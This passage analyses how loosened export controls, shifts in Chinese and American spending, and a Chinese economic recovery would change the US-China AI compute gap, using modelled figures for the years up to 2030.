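If export controls were loosened, the Chinese and American economies would have more equal effects on the compute gap. With free access to imports and rentals, halving Chinese spending raises the gap from 12 to 18, and halving American spending lowers it from 12 to 7. If Beijing also stopped favouring domestic chips, Chinese companies would face the same market as American ones, and a 10% change in Chinese budgets would affect the gap about as much as a 10% change in American ones. China's economy would then matter more if it were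 the less stable of the two, which is not obvious after this autumn's fall in AI shares.

A stronger economy could also help China win looser export controls in trade talks. Loosening the controls narrows the gap by 11 points, while a strong recovery alone narrows it by only 2, so even a modest influence on Washington would help China more than the extra spending. But most of China's bargaining power, such as its hold on rare earths, doesn't depend on its economic growth.

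Money also matters more over time, because the response of Chinese factories to it rises from 0.1 in 2027 to 0.6 in 2030. If a slump cut investment in 2027 and 2028, much of the drop in chip production would come after 2030.
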